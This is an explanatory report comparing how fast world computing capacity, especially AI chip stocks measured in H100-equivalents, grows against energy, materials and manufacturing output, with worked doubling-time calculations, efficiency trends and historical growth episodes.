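# Will computing or physical production grow faster? Forecasting computation, energy and materials output during rapid technological change

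## What is being compared, and how are the two linked?

Computing capacity is the number of operations per second existing machines can perform. Physical output is the energy, materials and machinery the world produces in a year, measured in joules, tonnes or units rather than money. Since electronic computers appeared, computing capacity has doubled every few months to every few years, while world energy and materials output has taken decades to double.

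Companies that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems are adding chips far faster than the world is adding power stations. AI may also come to run factories and robots with few workers, which could speed up physical production. Some forecasters extend past trends, some model economies in which machines do most of the work, and others calculate what physics allows. Their results are hard to compare unless we know what each forecaster is counting.

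### Stocks, yearly production and software

Growth in computing can mean growth in all existing machines (the stock) or in the machines that factories add each year. AI chips differ widely in computing capacity, so the research group Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion, described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

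By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, but fewer were running because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the operating stock at about 16 million if installation takes three months and about 12 million if it takes six. The total stock tripled during 2025, while newly installed capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* later estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024.

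If sales grow by a steady factor each year, the stock ends up growing by the same factor, because old chips become a negligible part of it. When that factor is 2.5, 60% of all the capacity ever sold was sold in the last twelve months and 84% in the last twenty-four. The two growth rates differ when sales growth changes. If sales stayed at their latest level, the stock would still rise by 60% in the first year, 37% in the second and 27% in the third, ignoring retirements. The computing available can therefore keep growing for years after chip production levels off.

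Physical production can be divided in the same way. Computing capacity is a rate of work, so its closest physical counterpart is the stock of power stations, engines and machine tools. New chips correspond to new turbines, and operations performed correspond to joules used. Many comparisons set chips against yearly energy use because those figures are readily available. This does little harm under steady growth, but in a period of change, equipment orders change before energy use does. Gas turbine orders jumped 70% in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). World energy demand grew 1.3% that year, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

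Computing capacity here means hardware only. An algorithm that does the same job with half the operations doubles what users get from that capacity but doesn't increase it. The difference is large in AI. The IEA finds that software and hardware improvements together have cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) estimates that the operations leading AI chips perform per joule have risen only about 1.4 times a year. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a roughly sevenfold yearly gain from software and everything else that chip specifications miss. This calculation is crude and applies to a fixed task. Users have meanwhile moved to video generation and AI agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer.

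### Growth rates and doubling times

Slow growth usually appears as a percentage and fast growth as a yearly factor. Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, puts both on one scale. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 2.1% a year lies between the rates at which world energy demand and world electricity demand grew in 2025. It means g = 1.021 and a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ 0.0208, or about 33 years. Growth of 2.5 times a year gives 0.693 ÷ 0.916, which is 0.76 years, or about nine months. The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for the first case and fails for the second: 2.5 times a year is growth of 150%, and 70 ÷ 150 would suggest less than six months.

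Over ten years the first quantity grows by 23%. The second grows about 9,500-fold.

### The problem of units

Statisticians measure computing by what machines do and energy by what machines consume, so technical progress raises the computing figure but not the energy figure. If a chip and a lamp both become twice as efficient and keep drawing the same amount of electricity, measured computing doubles, but measured energy use stays the same even though the lamp gives twice as much light.

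Lighting shows how far energy use can diverge from the service it provides. The website HumanProgress, reporting calculations by the economist William Nordhaus, gives 2.6 lumens per watt for an electric bulb of 1883 and 68.3 for a compact fluorescent lamp of 1992 (a lumen is a unit of visible light). If a town replaced the first with the second and kept its streets equally bright, energy statistics would show a 96% fall in the electricity used to light them. Measures in money can also miss such gains. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, found that conventional price indexes had understated the growth in the output of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the early nineteenth century. Spread over some 190 years, that is an error of nearly 4% a year, more than the growth rate of most physical quantities.

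Light is probably an extreme case. For the economy as a whole, a fairer counterpart to the computing operation is useful energy, meaning the motion, heat and light that machines deliver. It differs from primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before losses in power stations, engines and furnaces, and from final energy, which is what the customer buys. For a car, crude oil is the primary energy, gasoline is the final energy and propulsion is the useful energy. Official statistics have traditionally covered only primary and final energy, so the researcher Simon De Stercke compiled useful-energy accounts spanning a century.

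*A country-level primary-final-useful (CL-PFU) energy and exergy database* (Brockway, Heun and colleagues, 2024) has since measured the difference for the whole world. Between 1971 and 2020, primary energy grew 2.33-fold and useful energy 3.71-fold, or 1.7% and 2.7% a year. At those rates, primary energy doubles every 40 years and useful energy every 26. The correction is substantial by the standards of energy economics, but it closes almost none of the gap with a quantity that doubles in nine months. Useful energy also doesn't measure the final service, since better insulation keeps a house warm with less delivered heat and a lighter car carries the same passengers with less propulsion. Warmth, light and passenger-kilometres have no common unit, so the computing operation has no complete physical counterpart.

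The correction can also run the other way, by counting computing in joules. Here the gap shrinks dramatically. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and AI-focused data centres 50% more, by the IEA's figures, while electricity demand as a whole grew about 3%. Computing is still the faster of the two, but it looks like a booming industry rather than something that triples every year. (A tripled stock of chips and 50% more electricity would imply a doubling of efficiency in one year, which is more than chip specifications support. Timing probably explains part of this: the chip figure compares year-ends and includes chips not yet switched on, while the electricity figure covers consumption over the whole year.)

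The amount of work in one operation depends on the length of the numbers involved. Chips can work with long, precise numbers or short, rough ones, and Epoch AI notes that the peak rate usually rises in inverse proportion to the length. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore performs twice as many operations per second. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) reports that the American supercomputer El Capitan performed 1.81 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 64-bit numbers while drawing 29.7 megawatts, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per joule. The H100 chip reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, 23 times as many. Gurses counts a 64-bit operation as 64 elementary operations and a 16-bit operation as 16, which reduces the H100's advantage to about sixfold. Part of the remaining gap arises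 because the El Capitan figure was measured on a whole machine at work, whereas the H100 figure is the chip's specification.

Counting peak operations can also understate the growth of computing. Running AI agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of operations leaves out. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity for this kind of work had grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for capacity in 8-bit operations. Measuring services instead of operations would therefore widen the gap again, at least for this use. The choice of unit greatly changes the size of the gap, but computing grows faster than physical production on all these measures.

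### Computing as a use of power

Computers run on electricity, and this ties the two sides together. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, writes the link as an identity:

C = f × P × η

C is computing in operations per second, P is the total power available in watts, and f is the fraction of that power that goes to computing. The Greek letter η (eta) is computing efficiency, in operations per joule of electricity. A watt is a joule per second, so the units on the right side of the equation multiply out to operations per second. The equation is true by definition and doesn't explain which quantities cause changes in the others.

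Sharma estimates AI computing in 2024 from the power drawn by data centres, which averaged 47 gigawatts. Dividing by 1.3 removes cooling and other overheads, and AI used perhaps 5% to 30% of the remainder. At 10¹² operations per joule, that gives between 1.8 × 10²¹ and 11 × 10²¹ operations per second. Chip sales can be used to check this estimate. If 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 represented a tripling, the stock a year earlier was near 7 million. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak, so the whole stock could perform about 7 × 10²¹. This falls within Sharma's range. The range is wide, so the agreement is loose, but the two estimates share almost no data.

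The value of f depends on how P is defined, which often causes confusion. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 1.75 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That was about 1.7% of the world's electricity but only 0.3% of its total energy supply of 600 exajoules. Gurses estimates that delivering one unit of electricity takes 2.3 units of primary energy, which would raise data centres' share of the total energy supply to 0.7%.

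Measured efficiency also depends on where the power is metered. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that less than half of the power entering an AI data centre reaches the chips. The rest goes to cooling, networking and other equipment. Efficiency measured at the building's grid connection is therefore less than half the figure on the chip's data sheet. This matters little for growth rates as long as the overhead stays a constant proportion of total power.

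The growth form of the identity follows in two steps. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln C = ln f + ln P + ln η

Differentiating with respect to time then gives

growth rate of C = growth rate of f + growth rate of P + growth rate of η

These are continuous growth rates, the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Adding them is equivalent to multiplying the yearly factors. Large yearly percentages cannot be added this way.

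The data-centre power of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, a factor of 3.2. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a factor of a little over 4. Dividing the growth in computing by the growth in power gives an efficiency gain of a factor of about 1.3. Epoch AI derived the computing figures from the power figures and chip specifications, so this example illustrates the identity but does not test it.

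The fraction f is the only one of the three terms with an undisputed ceiling, since it cannot exceed one. Once f stops rising, computing can grow only as fast as power and efficiency together. If efficiency also stops improving, computing grows at the same rate as power. Computing can therefore keep growing faster than power only if efficiency keeps improving.

### A share that fills up

To see how soon the ceiling could matter, suppose computing grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4. World electricity, P, grows 2.9% a year, close to its recent average, and AI starts with 1% of it. That starting share is realistic. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, including overheads. Running continuously for a year, they would use 263 terawatt-hours, just under 1% of the world's electricity.

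AI's share must then grow each year by a factor of 2.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.029), or 1.735.

| Years from start | AI's share of electricity | Computing capacity in use (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 3% | 6 |
| 4 | 9% | 39 |
| 6 | 27% | 244 |
| 8 | 82% | 1,526 |
| 8.4 | 100% | about 2,100 |

The share passes 10% after 4.2 years and reaches 100% after 8.4. From then on, computing can grow by a factor of at most 1.4 × 1.029 = 1.44 a year, so its doubling time rises from nine months to 23. If efficiency also stops improving, growth falls to 2.9% a year and the doubling time rises to 24 years.

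The 2,100-fold increase is the product of a hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity, a 17-fold rise in efficiency and a 1.27-fold rise in electricity supply. On a logarithmic scale, three-fifths of the growth comes from diverting electricity from other uses, the only one of the three sources that is certain to run out.

The date when computing would use all electricity depends much more on efficiency than on computing's starting share or the growth of electricity supply. Starting from 2% instead of 1% brings that date forward by only fifteen months. Electricity growth of 10% a year, more than three times the assumed rate, postpones it by little more than a year. But if efficiency doubled every year instead of growing 1.4 times, computing would take almost 24 years to use all electricity.

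The calculation shows that the assumed growth rates cannot all persist for a decade, but it is not a forecast. Rising prices, local opposition or a lack of profitable uses would slow the growth long before AI took all the world's electricity. The IEA projects that data centres of every kind will use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, whereas in the example AI alone uses 16% after five years.

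Sharma argues that allocation, not physical capacity, is the binding constraint on machine cognition, because data centres use so little of the world's energy. This is a fair description of the present. Data centres used 0.24% of primary energy in 2024, which leaves room for a 400-fold increase. But at the pace of the example, that margin would last about eleven years.

The same mathematics applies within the AI industry. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, together hold 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and expand a third faster than the total. Within five years they would use about 80% of it, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world can build more computing capacity.

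So far the example has assumed that computing doesn't affect electricity growth. In practice it does affect physical production, because computers are used to design equipment, schedule factories and control power grids. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of the energy that final users consume, and that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in the same year. If the 4% increase applied to electricity and built up evenly over ten years, AI would fill its share about three weeks later. For computing to keep growing 2.5-fold a year after that, with efficiency still improving 1.4-fold a year, electricity supply would have to grow 79% a year, doubling every 14 months.

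## How fast has computing capacity grown?

Individual computers have come to perform more operations per second, per dollar and per joule of electricity, and the number of computers has also grown. These four quantities have grown at different rates, and only the last measures the world's total computing capacity.

### Operations per machine

The longest record of computing performance, in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), starts with manual calculation. It includes prices and performance for 253 devices, from the adding machine to the microprocessor. One unit of computing power is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds.

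Nordhaus used several tests of computing capacity because no single one suits both a clerk and a supercomputer. He compared machines from before about 1944 by the time they took to add. For later machines he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory and word length (how many digits a machine handles at once), then counts of instructions per second, and finally standard suites of programs that include chess and weather modelling. He linked the tests through reference machines. The VAX 11-780, for example, is rated by convention at one million instructions per second, and at 150 million units on Nordhaus's scale.

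Errors could build up along such a chain, so a colleague of Nordhaus checked the index by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell personal computer. The computer did this arithmetic at 470 billion times manual speed, compared with 410 billion in the chained index. That gap is trivial next to the growth being measured. A larger problem is that early machines could not attempt most of today's tasks, so Nordhaus thinks his index probably understates progress.

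Computing power per machine rose about two-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, an average of 20% a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years. Almost all of the growth came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before the Second World War, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person calculating by hand. The median machine of 2000–2006 was about 500 million times as powerful as the median machine of the 1940s, a doubling every two years.

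Rapid growth therefore began two decades before Moore's law, which often gets the credit. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip, at the size that minimized cost per component, had been doubling every year. According to Koomey, Berard and colleagues in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, he revised this to every two years in 1975, and the number of components on microprocessors actually doubled about every 1.8 years from 1971 to 2006. Moore never stated the popular version, that performance doubles every 18 months, though it does fit personal computers from 1975 to 2009. Moore's law is an observation about the chip industry, and it was partly self-fulfilling because chipmakers used it to set their targets.

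In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) used industry benchmarks to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. They found that processors' speed on a single task improved more slowly after about 2005, but throughput, the number of tasks that all the cores of a processor finish in a given time, kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015.

Growth in the speed of the largest machines also slowed for a while. According to Nordhaus's figures, the peak speed of the top supercomputer grew 87% a year from 1993 to 2006. According to Koomey, in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time*, it was still doubling about every year from 2002 to 2009, but only every 2.3 years over the following decade.

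An AI data centre can also work as one machine when it trains a single model. Epoch AI estimates that the record capacity for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, up from 100,000 for the largest known site in September 2024. Most of that increase came from putting more chips on one site, so growth per machine can reflect a bigger budget as much as better technology.

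### Operations per dollar

Dividing computing capacity by cost removes the effect of changes in spending. Nordhaus spread the price of each machine over its working life, added operating costs and corrected for inflation. By his estimates, the cost of a computation fell at a continuously compounded rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after 1980. Operations per dollar therefore doubled every 1.9 years in the earlier period and every 1.1 years in the later one.

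The cost of computation can fall much faster than the power of individual machines rises. The median machine in Nordhaus's sample was only twice as powerful in the 1980s as in the 1970s, but its computations cost less than a tenth as much, probably because the sample now included small personal computers as well as mainframes.

Other economists found slower declines. Two studies of personal computers in the 1990s estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell 37% to 38% a year, while Nordhaus's figure for 1990–2002 is 57.5%. Part of the difference is that the price of a whole computer includes disks, ports and casing, which don't get cheaper as fast as chips, so it falls more slowly than the price of computation. In late 2005, a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer containing it cost $809.

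For the years since 2000, Coyle and Hampton matched processors' benchmark scores to their release prices. They report rates in base-10 logarithms, so a reported decline of 10% a year means that performance per dollar grows 26% a year. The table converts their results to ordinary growth rates. CPUs are general-purpose processors, and GPUs are graphics processors, which perform many simple calculations in parallel and became the standard hardware for AI.

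| Hardware | Period | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 |
| CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 39% | 2.1 |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 21% | 3.7 |

The finding that CPU performance per dollar nearly stopped improving after 2015 is fragile, because it rests on an average of four benchmarks, one of which shows computation becoming more expensive. For throughput on whole-number tasks, performance per dollar still grew 12% a year, doubling about every six years. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but three of their four benchmarks also show a statistically significant slowdown in price declines after 2005.

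Performance per dollar has grown much faster for AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on them bought 49% more performance each year between 2023 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), which is a doubling time of 1.7 years. The gains come in jumps when buyers move to a new generation. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024, as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

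A longer comparison gives the same rate as the three-year trend, which could easily mislead because it includes one big jump. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was at launch in 2016, a gain that also averages 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's measure adjusts for the length of the numbers used in calculations, so shorter numbers alone don't explain the gain. Circuits built specifically for AI arithmetic probably explain much of the lead over ordinary GPUs. The figures use peak performance and cover only chips, not the servers and buildings around them. They also use what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers as the price of those companies' chips, which makes them look cheaper than chips sold on the open market.

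### Operations per joule

Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus and added measurements of electricity use. They divided the number of computations each computer could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. By this measure, computing efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now called Koomey's law. The trend began before the chip, with efficiency doubling every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, when computers ran on vacuum tubes.

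The efficiency and performance of personal computers both doubled about every one and a half years, so a computer at full load drew roughly as much power in 2009 as in 1975.

In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey re-examined the long-term trend and found that efficiency growth slowed after 2000, to a doubling every 2.6 years. New data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lay almost exactly on this slower trend. Over a decade, doubling every 2.6 years multiplies efficiency by 14, compared with 83 for doubling every 1.57 years.

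The efficiency of large machines grew slightly faster. Koomey's analysis found that the efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.1 years between 2009 and 2019, and a later study of high-performance machines found a doubling time of about 2.3 years from 2008 to 2023. The efficiency of the leading AI chips has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, doubling about every two years. All these estimates lie between 2 and 2.6 years, so the slowdown isn't limited to one type of machine.

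Its cause lies in how transistors use energy. A transistor is a switch, and each time it switches, it charges or discharges a tiny store of electric charge. The energy this takes is proportional to the capacitance (how much charge the store holds per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage:

E ∝ C × V²

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower the voltage by the same factor, a chip's power per square millimetre stays the same. Capacitance falls by k and the square of the voltage by k², so each switching takes k³ times less energy. The smaller transistor can also switch k times as often, so its power falls by only k². But k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, which cancels the saving. As long as this relationship, called Dennard scaling, held, each generation of chips had more and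 faster transistors and ran no hotter.

The obstacle was supply voltage, which stopped falling much below one volt in the early 2000s. A transistor switches on when the voltage passes a threshold, and below the threshold a small current still leaks through. Lowering the threshold by less than a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by ten. The leakage occurs because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross a barrier that should stop them, so better manufacturing cannot eliminate it in a conventional transistor at room temperature. If engineers lower only the supply voltage, transistors switch slowly, but if they also lower the threshold, a chip with billions of transistors wastes much of its power on leakage.

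With the voltage fixed, shrinking transistors reduces switching energy only by k instead of k³. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years and doubles the number of transistors per unit of area, so k is √2. Switching energy then falls by a factor of 2.8 per generation under Dennard scaling, which doubles efficiency every 1.3 years, but only by a factor of 1.4 at constant voltage, which doubles efficiency every four years. The measured doubling time rose from 1.57 years to 2.6, a smaller change than this simple model predicts. Designers kept finding other savings, such as by specialising circuits for one kind of work.

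The same physics explains why single-task speed suffered. If clock speeds had kept rising at constant voltage, the heat from each square millimetre would have doubled with every generation. Manufacturers therefore held clock speeds roughly level and used the extra transistors to build more cores. Extra cores help with work that splits into many parts, such as AI, but do little for a single chain of calculations. Koomey puts the end of Dennard scaling at around 2000, and Coyle and Hampton put it at around 2004.

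### World totals

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, 2011) calculates computing capacity by multiplying the estimated number of devices of each kind in use by their performance. It estimates that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, roughly 15,000 times as many as in 1986. Capacity grew 58% a year over that period, doubling every 18 months.

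As a rough check, Koomey and colleagues' figures imply that the total capacity of personal computers grew nearly 90% a year between 1985 and 2008, since the number in use grew 19% a year and performance doubled every 1.5 years. The gap between this and the other team's estimate probably comes from how each team measured performance, and it compounds to a factor of about 40 over two decades. World totals for this period are therefore much less certain than the records of individual machines.

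The best data for recent years cover only AI chips and are derived from company accounts. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI hardware each quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue among chip models, mostly based on the company's comments on its earnings, and uses estimated prices to estimate how many chips Nvidia shipped. It then converts these numbers into H100-equivalents. For example, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 B300 chips in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to 1.37 million H100s.

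For most of these estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. The estimates for Nvidia are the most reliable and those for Amazon the least. If an estimate is off by the same percentage every quarter, the total is wrong but the growth rate is unaffected, so the growth rates are more reliable than the totals.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling every seven months, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Although the estimate is described as growth in total capacity, the trend was fitted to quarterly sales. By October 2026 Epoch AI had split the period in two, with newly sold capacity growing about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and the arrival of the H100, and by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The two estimates agree well, because one year of sixfold growth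 followed by two years at 2.5 averages 3.3 a year.

The lower figure is the better guide to current growth, since nothing suggests that the surge of 2023 will repeat. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The sales figures also didn't yet include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, so the apparent slowdown may be a lull between generations.

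The stock takes time to reflect a change in sales. Ignoring retirements,

growth factor of the stock = 1 + (sales during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

In 2025 companies added about 13 million H100-equivalents to a stock of roughly 7 million, so the stock nearly tripled, although newly installed capacity rose only 2.7 times. The stock grew faster because the 2023 surge had made sales large relative to the small stock from earlier years, and this ratio takes time to settle. If sales grow 2.5 times a year from 2025, the formula gives stock growth of 2.6 times in 2026 and 2.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times in the year before November 2026.

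Computing as a whole has grown more slowly than AI computing, which started from a small base. The 20 million H100-equivalents of 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. Counting two of these as one 32-bit instruction gives about 10²² instructions per second, some 1,600 times Hilbert and López's total for 2007. That implies growth of about 50% a year over 18 years, close to the 58% a year they reported. The comparison is crude, because a peak operation on an AI chip is less versatile than an instruction on an ordinary computer and the 2025 figure leaves out every phone and laptop. It still suggests that the AI boom has mostly returned total computing to its old growth rate rather than raised it to a new one.

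### More spending, more chips or better chips?

The computing capacity sold equals spending multiplied by performance per dollar. It also equals the number of chips multiplied by the capacity of each, or the chips' total power draw multiplied by their computing efficiency. The table uses Epoch AI's sales and price data to split growth in capacity sold in each of these ways. The factors in each row multiply to give that growth, apart from rounding.

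| Period compared | Factor | Factor | Capacity sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | Spending × 3.1 | Performance per dollar × 1.2 | × 3.8 |
| 2024 to 2025 | Spending × 1.6 | Performance per dollar × 1.9 | × 3.1 |
| Late 2022 to late 2023, Nvidia only | Number of chips × 2.7 | Capacity per chip × 2.2 | × 5.8 |
| Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Number of chips × 1.2 | Capacity per chip × 2.4 | × 2.9 |
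| Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Power of chips × 2.0 | Operations per joule × 1.5 | × 3.0 |

(The last row leaves out an older Amazon chip for which the database has no power figure. The rows that use spending come from a separate price series with slightly different coverage, so they don't exactly match the others.)

Higher spending accounted for 85% of the growth in computing capacity in 2024, measured on a logarithmic scale. In 2025 it accounted for only 43%, and the rest came from more computing power per dollar. The number of chips sold hardly rose that year, because buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell chips, which each do far more computation.

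However, chips have become more capable partly by getting bigger. The B300 performs 2.5 times as many operations per second as the H100, but it draws up to 1,400 watts instead of 700 and costs about $43,000 instead of $25,000. The improvement is a factor of 1.5 per dollar and less than 1.3 per joule. Measuring performance per chip therefore overstates the pace of technical progress. Only the last row of the table shows the growing power needs of AI data centres.

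The balance between more chips and better chips can shift again quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom doubled the total capacity of the Google chips it shipped, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, while capacity per chip rose only about 20%.

The split between growth in spending and improvement in chips is steadier over several years. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has grown about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. If their spending on chips grows at the same rate, and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, the combined growth is 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the measured growth in newly sold capacity. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at the same rate, newly sold capacity would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months.

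## How fast have energy, materials and manufacturing grown?

Most measures of physical production have doubled every 13 to 32 years since the mid-twentieth century. Some industries have grown much faster for a few years or decades, usually because a new technology arrived or a government urgently wanted what they made. The long-run averages describe normal growth, so these fast episodes are better evidence of what happens when conditions change abruptly.

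### World totals

| Quantity | Period | Start | End | Yearly growth | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy supply | 1950–2025 | about 100 EJ | 600 EJ | 2.4% | 29 |
| Electricity | 1973–2025 | 6,100 TWh | 31,800 TWh | 3.2% | 22 |
| Crude steel | 1950–2025 | 189 Mt | 1,849 Mt | 3.1% | 23 |
| Cement | 1950–2025 | 133 Mt | 3,800 Mt | 4.6% | 16 |
| Primary aluminium | 1950–2025 | 1.5 Mt | 74 Mt | 5.3% | 13 |
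| Motor vehicles | 1950–2024 | 10.6 million | 92.5 million | 3.0% | 24 |
| All materials extracted | 1970–2024 | 30,000 Mt | 106,000 Mt | 2.4% | 30 |

(EJ stands for exajoules, TWh for terawatt-hours and Mt for million tonnes.)

World energy demand has grown sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) gives an average growth rate of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, or a doubling every 32 years. But growth has slowed over the long term. Energy use grew about 5% a year in the decade before the 1973 oil crisis, fast enough to double in 14 years. In the decade before 2025 it grew only 1.4% a year, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), a rate that would take 50 years to double it.

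For 2025 alone, the Energy Institute reports growth of 1.7%, compared with the IEA's 1.3%. The two organisations probably use different data and convert nuclear and renewable power into primary energy differently. These rates imply doubling times of 41 and 54 years, so a single year's figure is a poor guide to the doubling time when growth is this slow.

Electricity has grown faster than energy as a whole because users keep switching to it from other fuels. World electricity demand rose 2.8% in 2025 to 31,779 TWh, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith put its recent average growth at 2.9% a year, a rate that doubles demand every 24 years.

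Steel output has grown in bursts. The figures in worldsteel's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026) imply that world output doubled every 12 years between 1950 and 1970, while Europe and Japan rebuilt and richer households bought cars and appliances. Over the next three decades it grew at a rate that would take 58 years to double it. China's building boom then more than doubled world output between 2000 and 2017. Output peaked at 1,963 Mt in 2021 and was 6% lower in 2025.

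Cement production followed a similar path, doubling about every 13 years from 1950 to 2011 but growing only about 6% in total from 2011 to 2025. Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*, estimates that China made 1.7 billion of the world's 3.8 billion tonnes in 2025, down from 1.8 billion in 2024.

Aluminium, the newest of the major materials, has also grown fastest. Smelters worldwide made 6,800 tonnes in 1900. Output doubled every six years in the first half of the twentieth century and every 12 years in the second half, and has doubled every 16 years since 2000. Merrill (2026), in *Aluminum*, estimates that Chinese smelters produced 45 Mt in 2025, or 61% of the world total. The data company S&P Global reports that China accounted for almost all of the industry's growth for most of two decades, but has nearly reached the limit of 45 Mt a year it set itself in 2018. Merrill finds that resources of bauxite,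 the ore used to make aluminium, can meet demand well into the future.

The broadest physical measure is the total weight of the biomass, fossil fuels, metals and other minerals that people extract. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) reports that material use has more than tripled in 50 years and still grows more than 2.3% a year. DevelopmentAid (2024) gives the outlook's totals as 30 billion tonnes in 1970 and 106 billion now. A newer series in the United Nations' *Responsible consumption and production* shows faster growth, from 92.1 billion tonnes in 2015 to 115.1 billion in 2022, or 3.2% a year. Its 2022 figure exceeds the outlook's latest total, so the two series measure somewhat different things, and splicing them would exaggerate growth. Mining output alone grew at a rate closer to the outlook's. It rose from 11.3 billion tonnes in 2000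 to 19.4 billion in 2024, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *World Mining Data 2026* (2026), a rate that doubles output every 31 years.

Manufacturing output is harder to measure in physical units, because a tonne of ships and a tonne of microscopes have little in common. Statisticians usually measure it in money instead. The number of motor vehicles produced is a rough physical measure, since vehicles have served the same basic purpose for 75 years, although a modern car is safer, heavier and more complicated than one from 1950.

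Minor materials can grow much faster than these totals. According to the US Geological Survey, mines outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994, and the whole world produced about 290,000 tonnes in 2025. If we ignore the difference in coverage, output doubled every five and a half years. But all the lithium produced in 2025 weighed less than the steel the world makes in an hour and a half.

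### Episodes of fast growth

Rapid growth in one industry does not necessarily mean that total production is growing quickly. A new industry can double quickly because it is tiny, and an established one can double by taking workers, factories and metal from other industries, even if total production does not rise. The most relevant precedents for forecasting physical output are therefore those in which total production also rose.

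| Episode | Start | End | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| British coal | 15 Mt (1800) | 292 Mt (1913) | 26 years |
| British pig iron | 68,000 t (1788) | 2.7 Mt (1852) | 12 years |
| American electricity | 6 TWh (1902) | 117 TWh (1929) | 6.3 years |
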